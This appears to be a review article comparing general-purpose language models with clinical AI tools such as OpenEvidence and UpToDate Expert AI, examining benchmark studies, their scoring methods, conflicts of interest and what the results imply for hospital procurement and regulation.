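# General-purpose and medically specialised language models: which perform better, and what this means for buying and regulating clinical AI

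## The models, the products and the argument

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Doctors have asked these models clinical questions since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and can now choose between two kinds of supplier. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others sell general-purpose models, which people use for law, programming, homework and medicine. Other companies sell clinical tools, which are finished products for medical work. The two at the centre of the dispute are OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI, which the publisher Wolters Kluwer launched in September 2025 and built on its long-established reference work, UpToDate.

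In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, an academic hospital system in New York, published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which three general-purpose models outscored both tools. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both companies objected and that OpenEvidence asked the journal for a retraction. That same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result, based on a survey that OpenEvidence had run. Oermann and colleagues had concluded from their scores that scale, alignment and reasoning across fields may matter more than medical tuning, with consequences for procurement, reimbursement and regulation. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends a good deal on which part of a specialised product is specialised.

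### How a model is made

Every language model begins with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous quantity of text (web pages, books, program code, scientific papers) and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right fragment a little more probable. The text includes journal abstracts, patient leaflets and exam questions from the open web, so a general-purpose model finishes pretraining with a good deal of medical knowledge even if its developer didn't set out to build a medical model.

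A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers. Part of this later training is alignment. The term has wider meanings in AI safety, but in this dispute it covers only training that makes a model follow instructions and give the answers people judge best. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Alignment adds few facts, but it affects whether answers request missing details, express doubt or tell someone to call an ambulance, all of which can earn marks on a medical test.

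A company can make a medically tuned model by continuing an existing model's pretraining on medical journals and textbooks, or by fine-tuning it on medical questions and clinicians' feedback. Both methods change the weights of the original model, which is called the base model. Google's MedGemma, for instance, is a medically tuned version of Google's general-purpose Gemma.

Testing a tuned model beside its own base model is the cleanest way to measure what such training achieves, since nothing else differs between them. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) chose the 18 models they tested on *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese medical test, partly to allow such comparisons. The two rival 2026 studies could not make them, because they compared finished products from one group of companies with models from another.

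### How a product is built on a model

A language model's training data ends on some date, so the model lacks information about anything later. A 2023 Forbes profile, which OpenEvidence carries on its own site, gave the example of a question about Covid vaccines and that year's dominant variant, to which ChatGPT replied that it had no information after September 2021. Constant retraining would take a great deal of computing power. The usual remedy is retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system turns the user's question into a search, pulls passages from a collection of documents, and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.

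Retrieval is one layer of a product. Another is the company's standing instructions, which the user never sees and which set how long an answer should be, which warnings it must carry and when to decline. A third is the interface, which includes references, follow-up questions and perhaps a link to the patient's record. A company can build all this around somebody else's general-purpose model and have a credible medical product without training anything. Retrieval no longer separates clinical tools from general-purpose models, because general-purpose models can search the web; Feng and colleagues switched web search on for all three in their study. But a clinical tool may have better sources to search. OpenEvidence, for example, has agreements to use cancer guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network and a database of tumour mutations from Memorial Sloan Kettering, according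 to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

General-purpose models, medically tuned models and clinical tools are three different things, though writers on the subject often conflate them. A clinical tool is a product that may use either sort of model. The makers of the two disputed tools do not publish the architectures, and what they do publish does not establish which sort of model the tools use.

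Wolters Kluwer discloses more about the layers around the model. Its marketing document, *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*, describes several language models, more than 30 "agents" (components that each handle one part of the job) and more than 250 pieces of clinical logic and instruction. The system breaks a question into its elements, finds the relevant UpToDate content, checks its relevance and writes a reply from that content alone. The document does not name any of the language models. The description fits ordinary general-purpose models with these layers added, but it does not rule out tuned models.

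OpenEvidence makes stronger claims. When it announced a $250 million funding round, it described a set of proprietary models, each for a clinical sub-specialty, with a "conductor" that routes every question to the most suitable one. It also said that its system is trained only on medical journals and medical data. In September 2026 it named four models. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* lists Osler, the new default, which answers in under five seconds; Sackett, which takes about 30 seconds and searches more; Snow, which takes five minutes; and Darwin, which only selected partners can use. None of these descriptions identifies a base model. "Trained" could mean pretraining a model from scratch or lightly tuning another developer's model, and these would be very different evidence about the value of medical training. Outsiders also cannot tell versions apart. Feng and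 colleagues could record only the date on which they queried OpenEvidence, because it had no version number.

Commentators have guessed at the missing details. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, describes the product as retrieval-augmented generation on curated sources. Spichak calls it a language model trained on medical literature. *Medicine*, Dennstädt's article for the German technology site heise, has a headline about "specialized small language models", although neither company has disclosed the size of its models. How a tool was built affects what the *Nature Medicine* result shows. If a tool runs on a general-purpose model with no medical tuning and loses to another general-purpose model, the cause may be an older base model, a narrow library or an instruction to be brief, and the loss is not evidence against medical tuning.

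### Who uses them

Most of the figures come from the companies. OpenEvidence claims that more than 40% of US physicians use its service daily. Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenEvidence had 1.12 million verified US clinicians as of September 2026, including nurses and physician assistants, and quotes its founder, Daniel Nadler, as saying that it received over 40 million queries in 30 days. A study in *JAMA* in October 2026 analysed 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. By the end of that period, over 703,000 of them were active each month. About a third of the questions concerned treatment and 14% diagnosis. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, three of the study's authors are employees of the company.

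Wolters Kluwer claims that UpToDate as a whole has three million clinician users worldwide and 50 to 60 million consultations a month. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that more than 50 large US health systems had deployed Expert AI, a newer and smaller part of UpToDate, by November 2025.

Doctors' use of general-purpose models is harder to count, because nobody has to register as a doctor to use one. MedCity News (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which OpenEvidence accounted for 45% of reported AI use, so other tools made up more than half. Spichak reports that many hospitals are also giving staff chatbots built on general-purpose models, and plenty of doctors use both kinds of model. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and asks a general-purpose model for a second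 opinion on a tricky case.

### MedQA and HealthBench

Two benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, come up again and again in this literature. Oermann and colleagues used both.

MedQA is a multiple-choice exam. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 English questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination from real exam papers and mock tests that were free online, and set aside 1,273 of them for testing. Some questions ask for a single fact, but the more interesting ones describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis, the treatment or the next examination. In one, a 27-year-old man who recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancún has had pain on urination for three days. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus,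 tuberculosis and syphilis. The correct answer is chlamydia, and a model's choice is marked either right or wrong.

Jin and colleagues intended MedQA to test retrieval. Their systems had to find the relevant paragraphs in 18 supplied textbooks before choosing an answer. The best system got 36.7% right, while guessing would get 25%. Current models don't need the textbooks. TechTarget reports that on 660 MedQA questions OpenEvidence used in September 2026, Darwin got a perfect score and three general-purpose models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. The highest and lowest scores differ by only six questions, so MedQA can no longer usefully rank the best systems.

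HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user's message that the model under test must answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies, a median of 11 per conversation, which are used instead of an answer key. The conversations were largely written by language models, as *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese benchmark with HealthBench, points out. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades whether a reply meets each criterion, and OpenAI checked its grading against physicians'.

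Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for errors and dangerous omissions. The score for one conversation is

points of all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points available.

The overall score is the average of the conversation scores, limited to the range 0 to 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) specifies that every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

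*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an item that shows how the rule works. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed, that clotting factor has not stopped it, and that blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It takes away 10 if the reply never tells the user to call for emergency help. Ravichandran and colleagues tested their own company's assistant, which recommended fluids and more clotting factor but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. An opening sentence telling the clinician to call the rapid response team would have raised the score to 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The physicians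 had good reason to weight that sentence heavily, but a model could learn to write it through alignment alone, without knowing anything more about haemophilia.

### The argument in five steps

The case against specialised products, set out in full below, is a reconstruction. Oermann and colleagues offered its later claims as possibilities.

1. General-purpose models score higher than clinical tools on medical tests.
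2. Those scores measure medical competence.
3. The general-purpose models score higher because of their scale, their alignment and their broad reasoning.
4. So buyers should not pay for medical specialisation as such.
5. So separate regulatory categories for clinical and general language models lose their basis.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. For example, Feng and colleagues found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three general-purpose models. If that result holds up, the claim about scores, which is the argument's first premise, is false. Medical training might still be worth little, because Feng and colleagues credit the product's lead to "targeted engineering and customization", which a company could apply to any developer's model.

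Alternatively, the scores may be accurate but measure something other than clinical ability. Peer reviewers of the *Nature Medicine* study raised the issue of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall, so its score would not show whether it is better at clinical work.

Secrecy about architectures weakens the causal claim most. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that sufficiently large general models often outperform "smaller bespoke models". That may well be true, but it explains this result only if the tools that performed worse are smaller bespoke models, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they are. A buyer might not care, because a hospital can prefer a system that reliably gives better answers without knowing why it does.

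When the study came out, TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* presented it as a challenge to the case for buying specialised tools. But a hospital that buys a clinical tool also gets licensed content, a connection to its electronic health record (EHR) system and a supplier that is accountable for the product, and benchmark scores don't measure any of these. Hospitals also don't always have to pay for a specialised tool. OpenEvidence is free to doctors and earns its money from advertising, and in December 2026 it began offering hospitals free system-wide deployment, as Hughes reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (2026). For a hospital that takes the offer, the choice depends on factors other than the licence fee.

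The conclusion about regulation goes furthest beyond the scores. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it, so high scores for a general-purpose model do not remove the regulatory distinction between it and a medical product. The conclusion could still be right for reasons unrelated to scores. If doctors ask the same questions of both kinds of system and act on the answers in the same way, a regulator might decide to treat them alike whichever scores higher.

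## Head-to-head tests of general models and clinical tools

The argument against specialised products begins with a claim about how they score against general-purpose models. Oermann and colleagues and Feng and colleagues tested this and reached opposite results. A third group, based mainly at Stanford and Harvard, scores answers by the harm they could do to a patient, and found that four clinical tools did better than the best general-purpose models.

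### Exam questions and HealthBench prompts

*General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, a *Nature Medicine* paper by Krithik Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues, tested five systems on 500 questions drawn at random from MedQA and 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench. The systems were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search switched on, and the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On MedQA, GPT-4.1 extracted each system's final choice and compared it with the answer key. On HealthBench, the three general-purpose models being tested also served as judges, deciding by majority vote whether an answer met each criterion.

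The general-purpose models outscored the clinical tools on both benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 had the highest HealthBench score, but some of the margins were tiny. Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by 0.6 percentage points, or three questions in 500, which is a tie for practical purposes. The strongest case for Claude would be that it got three questions right that OpenEvidence missed, and OpenEvidence never did the reverse. Even then, if the two were equally accurate, all three questions would favour the same system a quarter of the time by chance.

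The systems were also tested at different times. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers queried the general-purpose models in February 2026, but the clinical tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers dated from September to November 2025. In the first version of the study, a preprint by Vishwanath, Oermann and co-authors (2025), the general-purpose models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers switched to newer models during peer review but kept the tools' old benchmark answers. The general-purpose models were already ahead in the preprint, so the mismatch did not create the overall result, but it could easily account for a difference of three questions.

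The reviewers' most obvious worry was contamination, because both benchmarks are public and the authors had not checked for overlap with training data. One reviewer added that a public benchmark partly measures how new a model is, which favours companies that release models often. OpenEvidence made the same complaint after publication in a LinkedIn post, which Kucharski quotes at length in *Benchmark bickering*. The company is not well placed to make it. Kucharski points out that OpenEvidence had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that, three months after attacking the use of MedQA, the company announced Darwin's perfect score on the same benchmark, a result that contamination would also undermine.

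The reviewers' other complaint concerned the judges. OpenAI built HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did all the grading in the first version, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came top. One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity", because a model trained to one company's idea of a good answer will do well when that company also sets the criteria and does the grading. The authors replaced GPT-4.1 with the panel of three, which the reviewer thought reduced the problem but did not solve it. Other evidence supports the reviewer. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat comparisons that physicians had already made, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Pooling the three did not help much. The correlation between the pooled rankings and the physicians' was −0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a result by Nasser,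 who found almost no agreement between models asked to give answers an absolute score. HealthBench grades are probably more reliable than those scores, because deciding yes or no on each criterion is easier. Still, the authors eventually called HealthBench supplementary and made a new test, with human raters, their primary evidence.

### Clinicians' questions at NYU

The journal's editor had asked for a blinded clinician evaluation, so the authors built one from 100 anonymised queries that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's privacy-compliant version of GPT during routine care. The queries had never been public, so no model could have trained on them. The authors also added a sixth system, the AI Overview that Google displays above its search results, to represent what any clinician can use for free.

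Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of them, chosen at random, scored each answer from 1 to 4 on clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and could flag it as harmful or as containing a hallucination (an invented claim). With six systems and 100 queries, this produced 1,800 sets of ratings. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. Google's AI Overview averaged 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. The only statistically significant differences were between the first three systems and the last three, so the two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, did about as well as Google's free AI Overview.

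Agreement between the raters on individual answers was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.10 and 0.20. The authors replied that 89% to 95% of paired ratings fell within one point of each other, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most scores on the four-point scale were 3 or 4. A better defence is that the physicians agreed much more about the systems than about single answers. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.65, and each of the twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Each rated about 25 answers from each system, enough to average out much of the noise. But the physicians could also have agreed because they had similar tastes. Ghassemi told Spichak that she expected this kind of rating to favour general-purpose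 models, which are more fluent and conversational. Even so, she and Rodman both considered the ratings the most compelling part of the study.

The rates of harm and hallucination flags did not differ significantly between the six systems. Cochran's Q, which tests whether a yes-or-no outcome occurs at different rates when several systems answer the same questions, was 4.00 for harm (P = 0.55) and 5.00 for hallucinations (P = 0.42). These round values suggest very few flags. With six systems, a single flagged answer in the whole study would give exactly 5, and two flags on different systems and different queries would give exactly 4, though some larger combinations also fit. A test with so few events could miss a real difference in safety, so the result is only weak evidence that the systems are equally safe. It also does not support the idea that clinical tools are safer.

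OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84, and the authors concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". Their supplementary table suggests that omissions were also a problem. They sorted 101 optional comments that raters had attached to low-scoring answers, some into more than one category. OpenEvidence drew 13 complaints of disorganised writing, while the other systems drew between zero and three each. But it also drew 15 complaints of incomplete clinical content and 12 of safety-critical omissions, compared with eight and four for GPT-5.2. Complaints of factual error were rare for every system, with four for OpenEvidence, three each for GPT and Claude, and one for Gemini. UpToDate, which had the lowest average score, drew about as many complaints as GPT or Claude. The authors devised the categories after reading the comments, so the counts are only a rough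 guide, but they are consistent with OpenEvidence's answers being mostly correct but incomplete and hard to read.

In a statement to Spichak, UpToDate's owner raised different objections, criticising the study's "limited, non-reproducible sample" and lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. The first criticism is fair. The researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set, so nobody else can test a newer product on the same 100 queries.

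### What to do with refusals

UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19 of the 100 queries. Google's AI Overview refused six, and the others between one and three each. The authors left refusals out of the averages, so UpToDate's 3.17 describes only the 81 queries it answered. A clinician who gets a refusal has no answer, and one could reasonably give it the lowest mark, 1. UpToDate's average then becomes

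(81 × 3.17 + 19 × 1) ÷ 100 ≈ 2.76.

Gemini, with two refusals, hardly moves:

(98 × 3.62 + 2 × 1) ÷ 100 ≈ 3.57.

The gap between them grows from 0.45 points to 0.81. If we instead assume that every refusal was exactly right and deserved a 4, UpToDate's score rises to about 3.33, above OpenEvidence but still below all three general-purpose models. So UpToDate trails them under either assumption, but the size of its deficit depends heavily on how refusals are scored.

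Whether a refusal is a failure depends on the query. When UpToDate's content, the tool's only source, does not cover a question, a reference work should refuse to answer. A doctor who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a wrong dose may not realise it is wrong. Refusing is also correct when the evidence cannot settle the question, although it would be more useful to say so and explain why. But if the answer is in the library and the system fails to find it, the refusal is a failure and wastes time that a clinician may not have.

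A fourth possibility is that the product was not designed to handle the query. People ask general chatbots for many kinds of help, and the study's scoring guide made an exception for queries that asked for patient-facing language, so some of the 100 queries probably asked for a piece of writing. A refusal to draft a letter has little to do with medical competence, though it is a reason to keep a second tool available. Sorting the 19 refused queries into these groups would require reading them, and the authors have not released them.

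### Questions from OpenEvidence's own users

Feng and colleagues took questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. They removed follow-up questions and tasks such as translation and summarising, and had a model lightly reword the rest to protect privacy. Many are short requests for a fact or a recommendation, such as what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass, or how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar control in a patient with prediabetes. Physicians rated answers to 620 of these questions across 30 specialties.

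The raters were 149 practising US physicians, each of whom received questions from their own specialty. They saw two anonymous answers side by side, from a random pair among OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and said which was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. They could also call the two about equal. The main measure is the win difference:

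(comparisons won − comparisons lost) ÷ all comparisons.

The win difference runs from −100% to 100%, and 0 means that a system won as often as it lost. OpenEvidence's win difference was 25 points on accuracy (95% interval 18 to 31), 26 on verifiability, 30 on clinical utility, 31 on completeness and 39 on source quality (32 to 46). On accuracy, Claude and Gemini scored close to zero and GPT-5.5 scored −21.

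These figures show how often physicians preferred an answer, not that OpenEvidence was 25% more accurate. When physicians compared answers on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of cases, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two about equal in 40%. They preferred OpenEvidence to Claude in 38%. When the researchers counted only verdicts of "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy lead shrank from 25 points to 10.

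OpenEvidence helped design the study's data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. None of the authors is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical plan in advance, one of them ran the analysis without knowing which system was which, and they have released the questions, answers and ratings. This makes a manipulated analysis unlikely, and most of the remaining risk lies in the stages the company ran. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) finished the survey. Just over half of those had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised or liked its writing style. Its accuracy lead was 34 points among its users and 23 among the rest, so familiarity seems to have helped but does not explain the lead.

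Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy deficit disappeared when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17 points when its answer was shorter. Its largest lead, on source quality, is the hardest to interpret because physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations and could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned. A smaller group who saw the citations favoured OpenEvidence even more, by 59 points, but the citations may have revealed which product was which.

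These physicians did not agree with one another much more than the NYU raters had. Weighted kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues describe the higher figures as moderate to high, but the usual label for that range is "fair". If disagreement among raters is a reason to dismiss the *Nature Medicine* study, it is nearly as strong a reason to doubt this one.

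### Scoring answers by potential harm

The third comparison has no company behind it. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases across ten specialties from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They altered the cases to protect the patients and wrote ten variants of each, with changes that should not affect the advice. For every case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, from ordering a blood test to sending the patient to the emergency department. Three physicians then rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9.

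The rating determines both the kind of error and its weight. A reply should include any action rated 7 or more, and leaving it out is an error of omission. A reply should not include an action rated 3 or less, and recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe potential harm, 2 and 8 moderate, 3 and 7 mild, with weights of 24, 8 and 1. From these weights come two figures. Precision is the weighted share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. The main score, called F1, combines them:

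F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, one in each tier, with a total weight of 33. A reply that recommends only the moderate and mild actions has perfect precision, but its recall is 9 ÷ 33, or 0.27, and its F1 is 0.43. A reply that recommends only the severe-tier action has a recall of 24 ÷ 33, or 0.73, and an F1 of 0.84. The second reply is shorter but scores almost twice as high, because it includes the action whose omission would harm the patient most.

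In one real case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medication. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

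In the benchmark's first release, in December 2025, clinical tools had only a slight edge. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists the clinical tool AMBOSS LiSA first with 62.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 59.9%, Glass Health, also a clinical tool, with 59.0%, and GPT-5 with 58.3%. The revised version of summer 2026 gives clinical tools a clearer lead, though its new scoring means the numbers can't be compared with the earlier ones. It tests 20 recent language models and four clinical tools. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) names the four as its own LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health; UpToDate Expert AI was not included. These tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe error. Across all systems, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. As a group, the tools also had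 higher F1 scores than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which may favour the clinical tools. A company that sells to doctors can write standing instructions that call for a complete plan, including follow-up and warnings to the patient, while a general-purpose model has to infer how much detail the doctor wants. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding a prompt that asked for completeness. It raised the general-purpose models' scores and lowered the clinical tools', presumably because the tools' own instructions already asked for completeness. The clinical tools still scored higher as a group under every prompt, so such simple instructions explain only part of the gap.

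The objections to the *Nature Medicine* benchmarks have less force here. Gemini models grade the answers, which should favour general-purpose models if it favours any, but the clinical tools still won. The grader also agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). The researchers published 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. To see what contamination would look like, they had two models memorise the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems in the comparison showed that pattern. Several of the authors consult for Google, Google DeepMind or Meta, and they report no ties to the makers of the four tools, so their outside interests do not favour the clinical tools.

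The four tools in the full test may be better than the average clinical product. The researchers asked several companies for automated access and could run the full test only on tools whose makers agreed. A company that expected its tool to do badly had good reason to refuse.

The companies have advertised the results selectively. AMBOSS reports that it came first, with an F1 of 86% and the 2.9% severe-error rate. Doximity's July announcement, *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026), claimed that its product had beaten OpenEvidence. The October version of the same announcement, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), leaves OpenEvidence out. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four, so the benchmark gives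 a buyer little reason to prefer one of them on safety.

OpenEvidence advised taking the benchmark "with a grain of salt" and drew attention to a randomised trial in the same study. In the trial, Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write management plans, some with GPT-5.4, some with any resource they liked and some without AI. Plans scored higher in both groups where AI was allowed than in the group without it. In its press release, OpenEvidence (2026) reported that physicians with a free choice had used its product for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots together for 19.8%. There were 202 such responses, so the figures are about 45 and 40. The difference of five responses is some evidence of the product's popularity but doesn't show whether its answers were better.

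### Access to the products, and the alleged conflict of interest

Oermann and colleagues queried the general-purpose models through an API, which lets one program send requests directly to another, but typed their questions to the clinical tools into a web browser by hand. A reviewer objected that a browser product may have hidden instructions, length limits and formatting that an API does not. The team replied that they had to use the browser because the tools offered no public API. The reviewer also suggested matching the length and format of the answers, but the team declined, arguing that layout and wordiness are part of what a clinician gets from a product.

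That reply is sensible if the question is which product to use today, but it weakens any inference about what medical specialisation achieves. The reply also assumes that the raters saw what a user would see. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API because copying answers out of the web page can damage their formatting or cut them short. If something like that happened at NYU, it would have lowered OpenEvidence's scores most on clarity, where it did worst. The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested some clinical products both through an API and by hand. The answers collected by hand scored lower every time, though those tests took place a few weeks earlier, so product updates could partly explain the difference.

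OpenEvidence's most serious accusation also concerns access. The company says that the NYU authors had asked for its API to power a competing in-house product, that it declined, and that "this paper coincidentally appeared". Its letter asking the journal for a retraction also demanded a public apology. Oermann told Spichak that the authors stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the hospital and the journal required. Little of this can be settled from public records. The authors began querying OpenEvidence in September 2025 and submitted the paper on 1 December, but the alleged request was private, and Kucharski also declines to judge the claims about non-public events.

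Even if true, the accusation would not show that the scores are wrong. The raters did not know which system they were rating, so a grudge among the authors could not have influenced the marks directly. It could have influenced which queries the authors chose and how they collected the answers, which is a reason to want the full data released. OpenEvidence had a more direct financial interest in the study by Feng and colleagues, who disclosed it, and the choice of questions and collection of data are the sensitive points there too. The company's complaint that the authors added the NYU queries only after criticism is even weaker, because the editor had asked for such a test and peer review is meant to get authors to fill gaps.

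### Why the results differ

The three tests with clinical queries differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | Questions | Judges | What they judged | OpenEvidence tested | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oermann and colleagues | 100, from NYU Langone's in-house GPT | 12 physicians | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | February 2026, by browser | General-purpose models |
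| Feng and colleagues | 620, from OpenEvidence | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | Two answers side by side | June 2026, by API | OpenEvidence |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 Stanford consultations and 1,000 variants | Gemini models applying physicians' ratings | Recommended actions, weighted by harm | May to June 2026, by API | Clinical tools |

The first possible explanation for the disagreement is the source of the questions. Each of the two rival studies took its questions from users of one of the competing kinds of system, and each found that kind ahead. Clinicians who use several tools don't ask them all the same things, and a company can tune its product to the questions it receives. But the source of the questions cannot explain all of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues also had their physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, which came from neither group of users,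 and OpenEvidence still led on all five criteria, though its lead on accuracy fell from 25 points to 14. Using questions from OpenEvidence's own users plausibly added roughly ten points to its lead, and something else accounts for the rest.

Results on the HealthBench questions also depended heavily on how answers were judged. OpenEvidence trailed the general-purpose models when a panel of models applied the official criteria, but led when physicians chose the answer they preferred. Fixed criteria and free preferences seem to reward different answers. The switch from models to physicians as judges is probably not the main reason, because when Feng and colleagues had models make side-by-side comparisons on the OpenEvidence queries, the models' rankings generally had the same winner as the physicians', though most of the order differed.

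The choice of criteria also favoured different systems in the two studies. The NYU physicians rated clarity, OpenEvidence's worst dimension. The physicians in the other study rated source quality and verifiability, which OpenEvidence, a product built around citations, is designed to offer. The studies' findings on correctness differ less than their headline results. Oermann and colleagues told their reviewers that OpenEvidence's correctness was comparable with that of the other systems, and the accuracy lead in the other study was the smallest of its five leads.

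The raters differed as well. Feng and colleagues note that the twelve NYU raters came from one institution and, as far as anyone knows, did not rate questions from their own specialties. Specialists are better placed to notice a subtle error or an outdated recommendation. But nobody knows how the 1.2% of physicians who completed OpenEvidence's survey compare with the rest.

The remaining difference between the two rival studies is the versions they tested. Both included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can serve as a rough baseline. Gemini had the highest average in the NYU study in February, well above OpenEvidence, but in June physicians preferred OpenEvidence. Gemini had changed little or not at all between the studies, whereas OpenEvidence was four months newer and the June researchers accessed it through an API, which the February researchers had not. Either change could have improved OpenEvidence's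 answers, but the published results cannot separate their effects because both happened together. A researcher could isolate the effect of the API by collecting OpenEvidence's answers to the same questions with and without it on the same day.

The rest of the argument should therefore not rely on the claim that general-purpose models score higher than clinical tools. That claim held for two products in early 2026, on one hospital's questions and by one set of criteria. The test with the least commercial involvement favours the clinical tools, though it did not include UpToDate Expert AI, the tool that did worst at NYU.

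Newer models have not so far reversed that ranking. Mullie lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the models that Doximity's product beat on the Stanford and Harvard benchmark, although this is Doximity's account of its own product's performance. OpenEvidence also released new models in September 2026, after all three studies.

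## What medical training adds to a language model

The head-to-head tests of finished products could not isolate the effect of medical training. When a model's base is known, researchers can test whether tuning improved that base and whether the tuned model beats the best general-purpose model available at the time. A tuned model may clearly outperform its own base but still be clearly worse than a newer or larger untuned model. A company deciding whether to pay for tuning needs the comparison with the base, while a hospital choosing a model needs the comparison with the best alternative. Researchers who seem to disagree about medical tuning have often just made different comparisons.

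### From Med-PaLM to the first same-base tests

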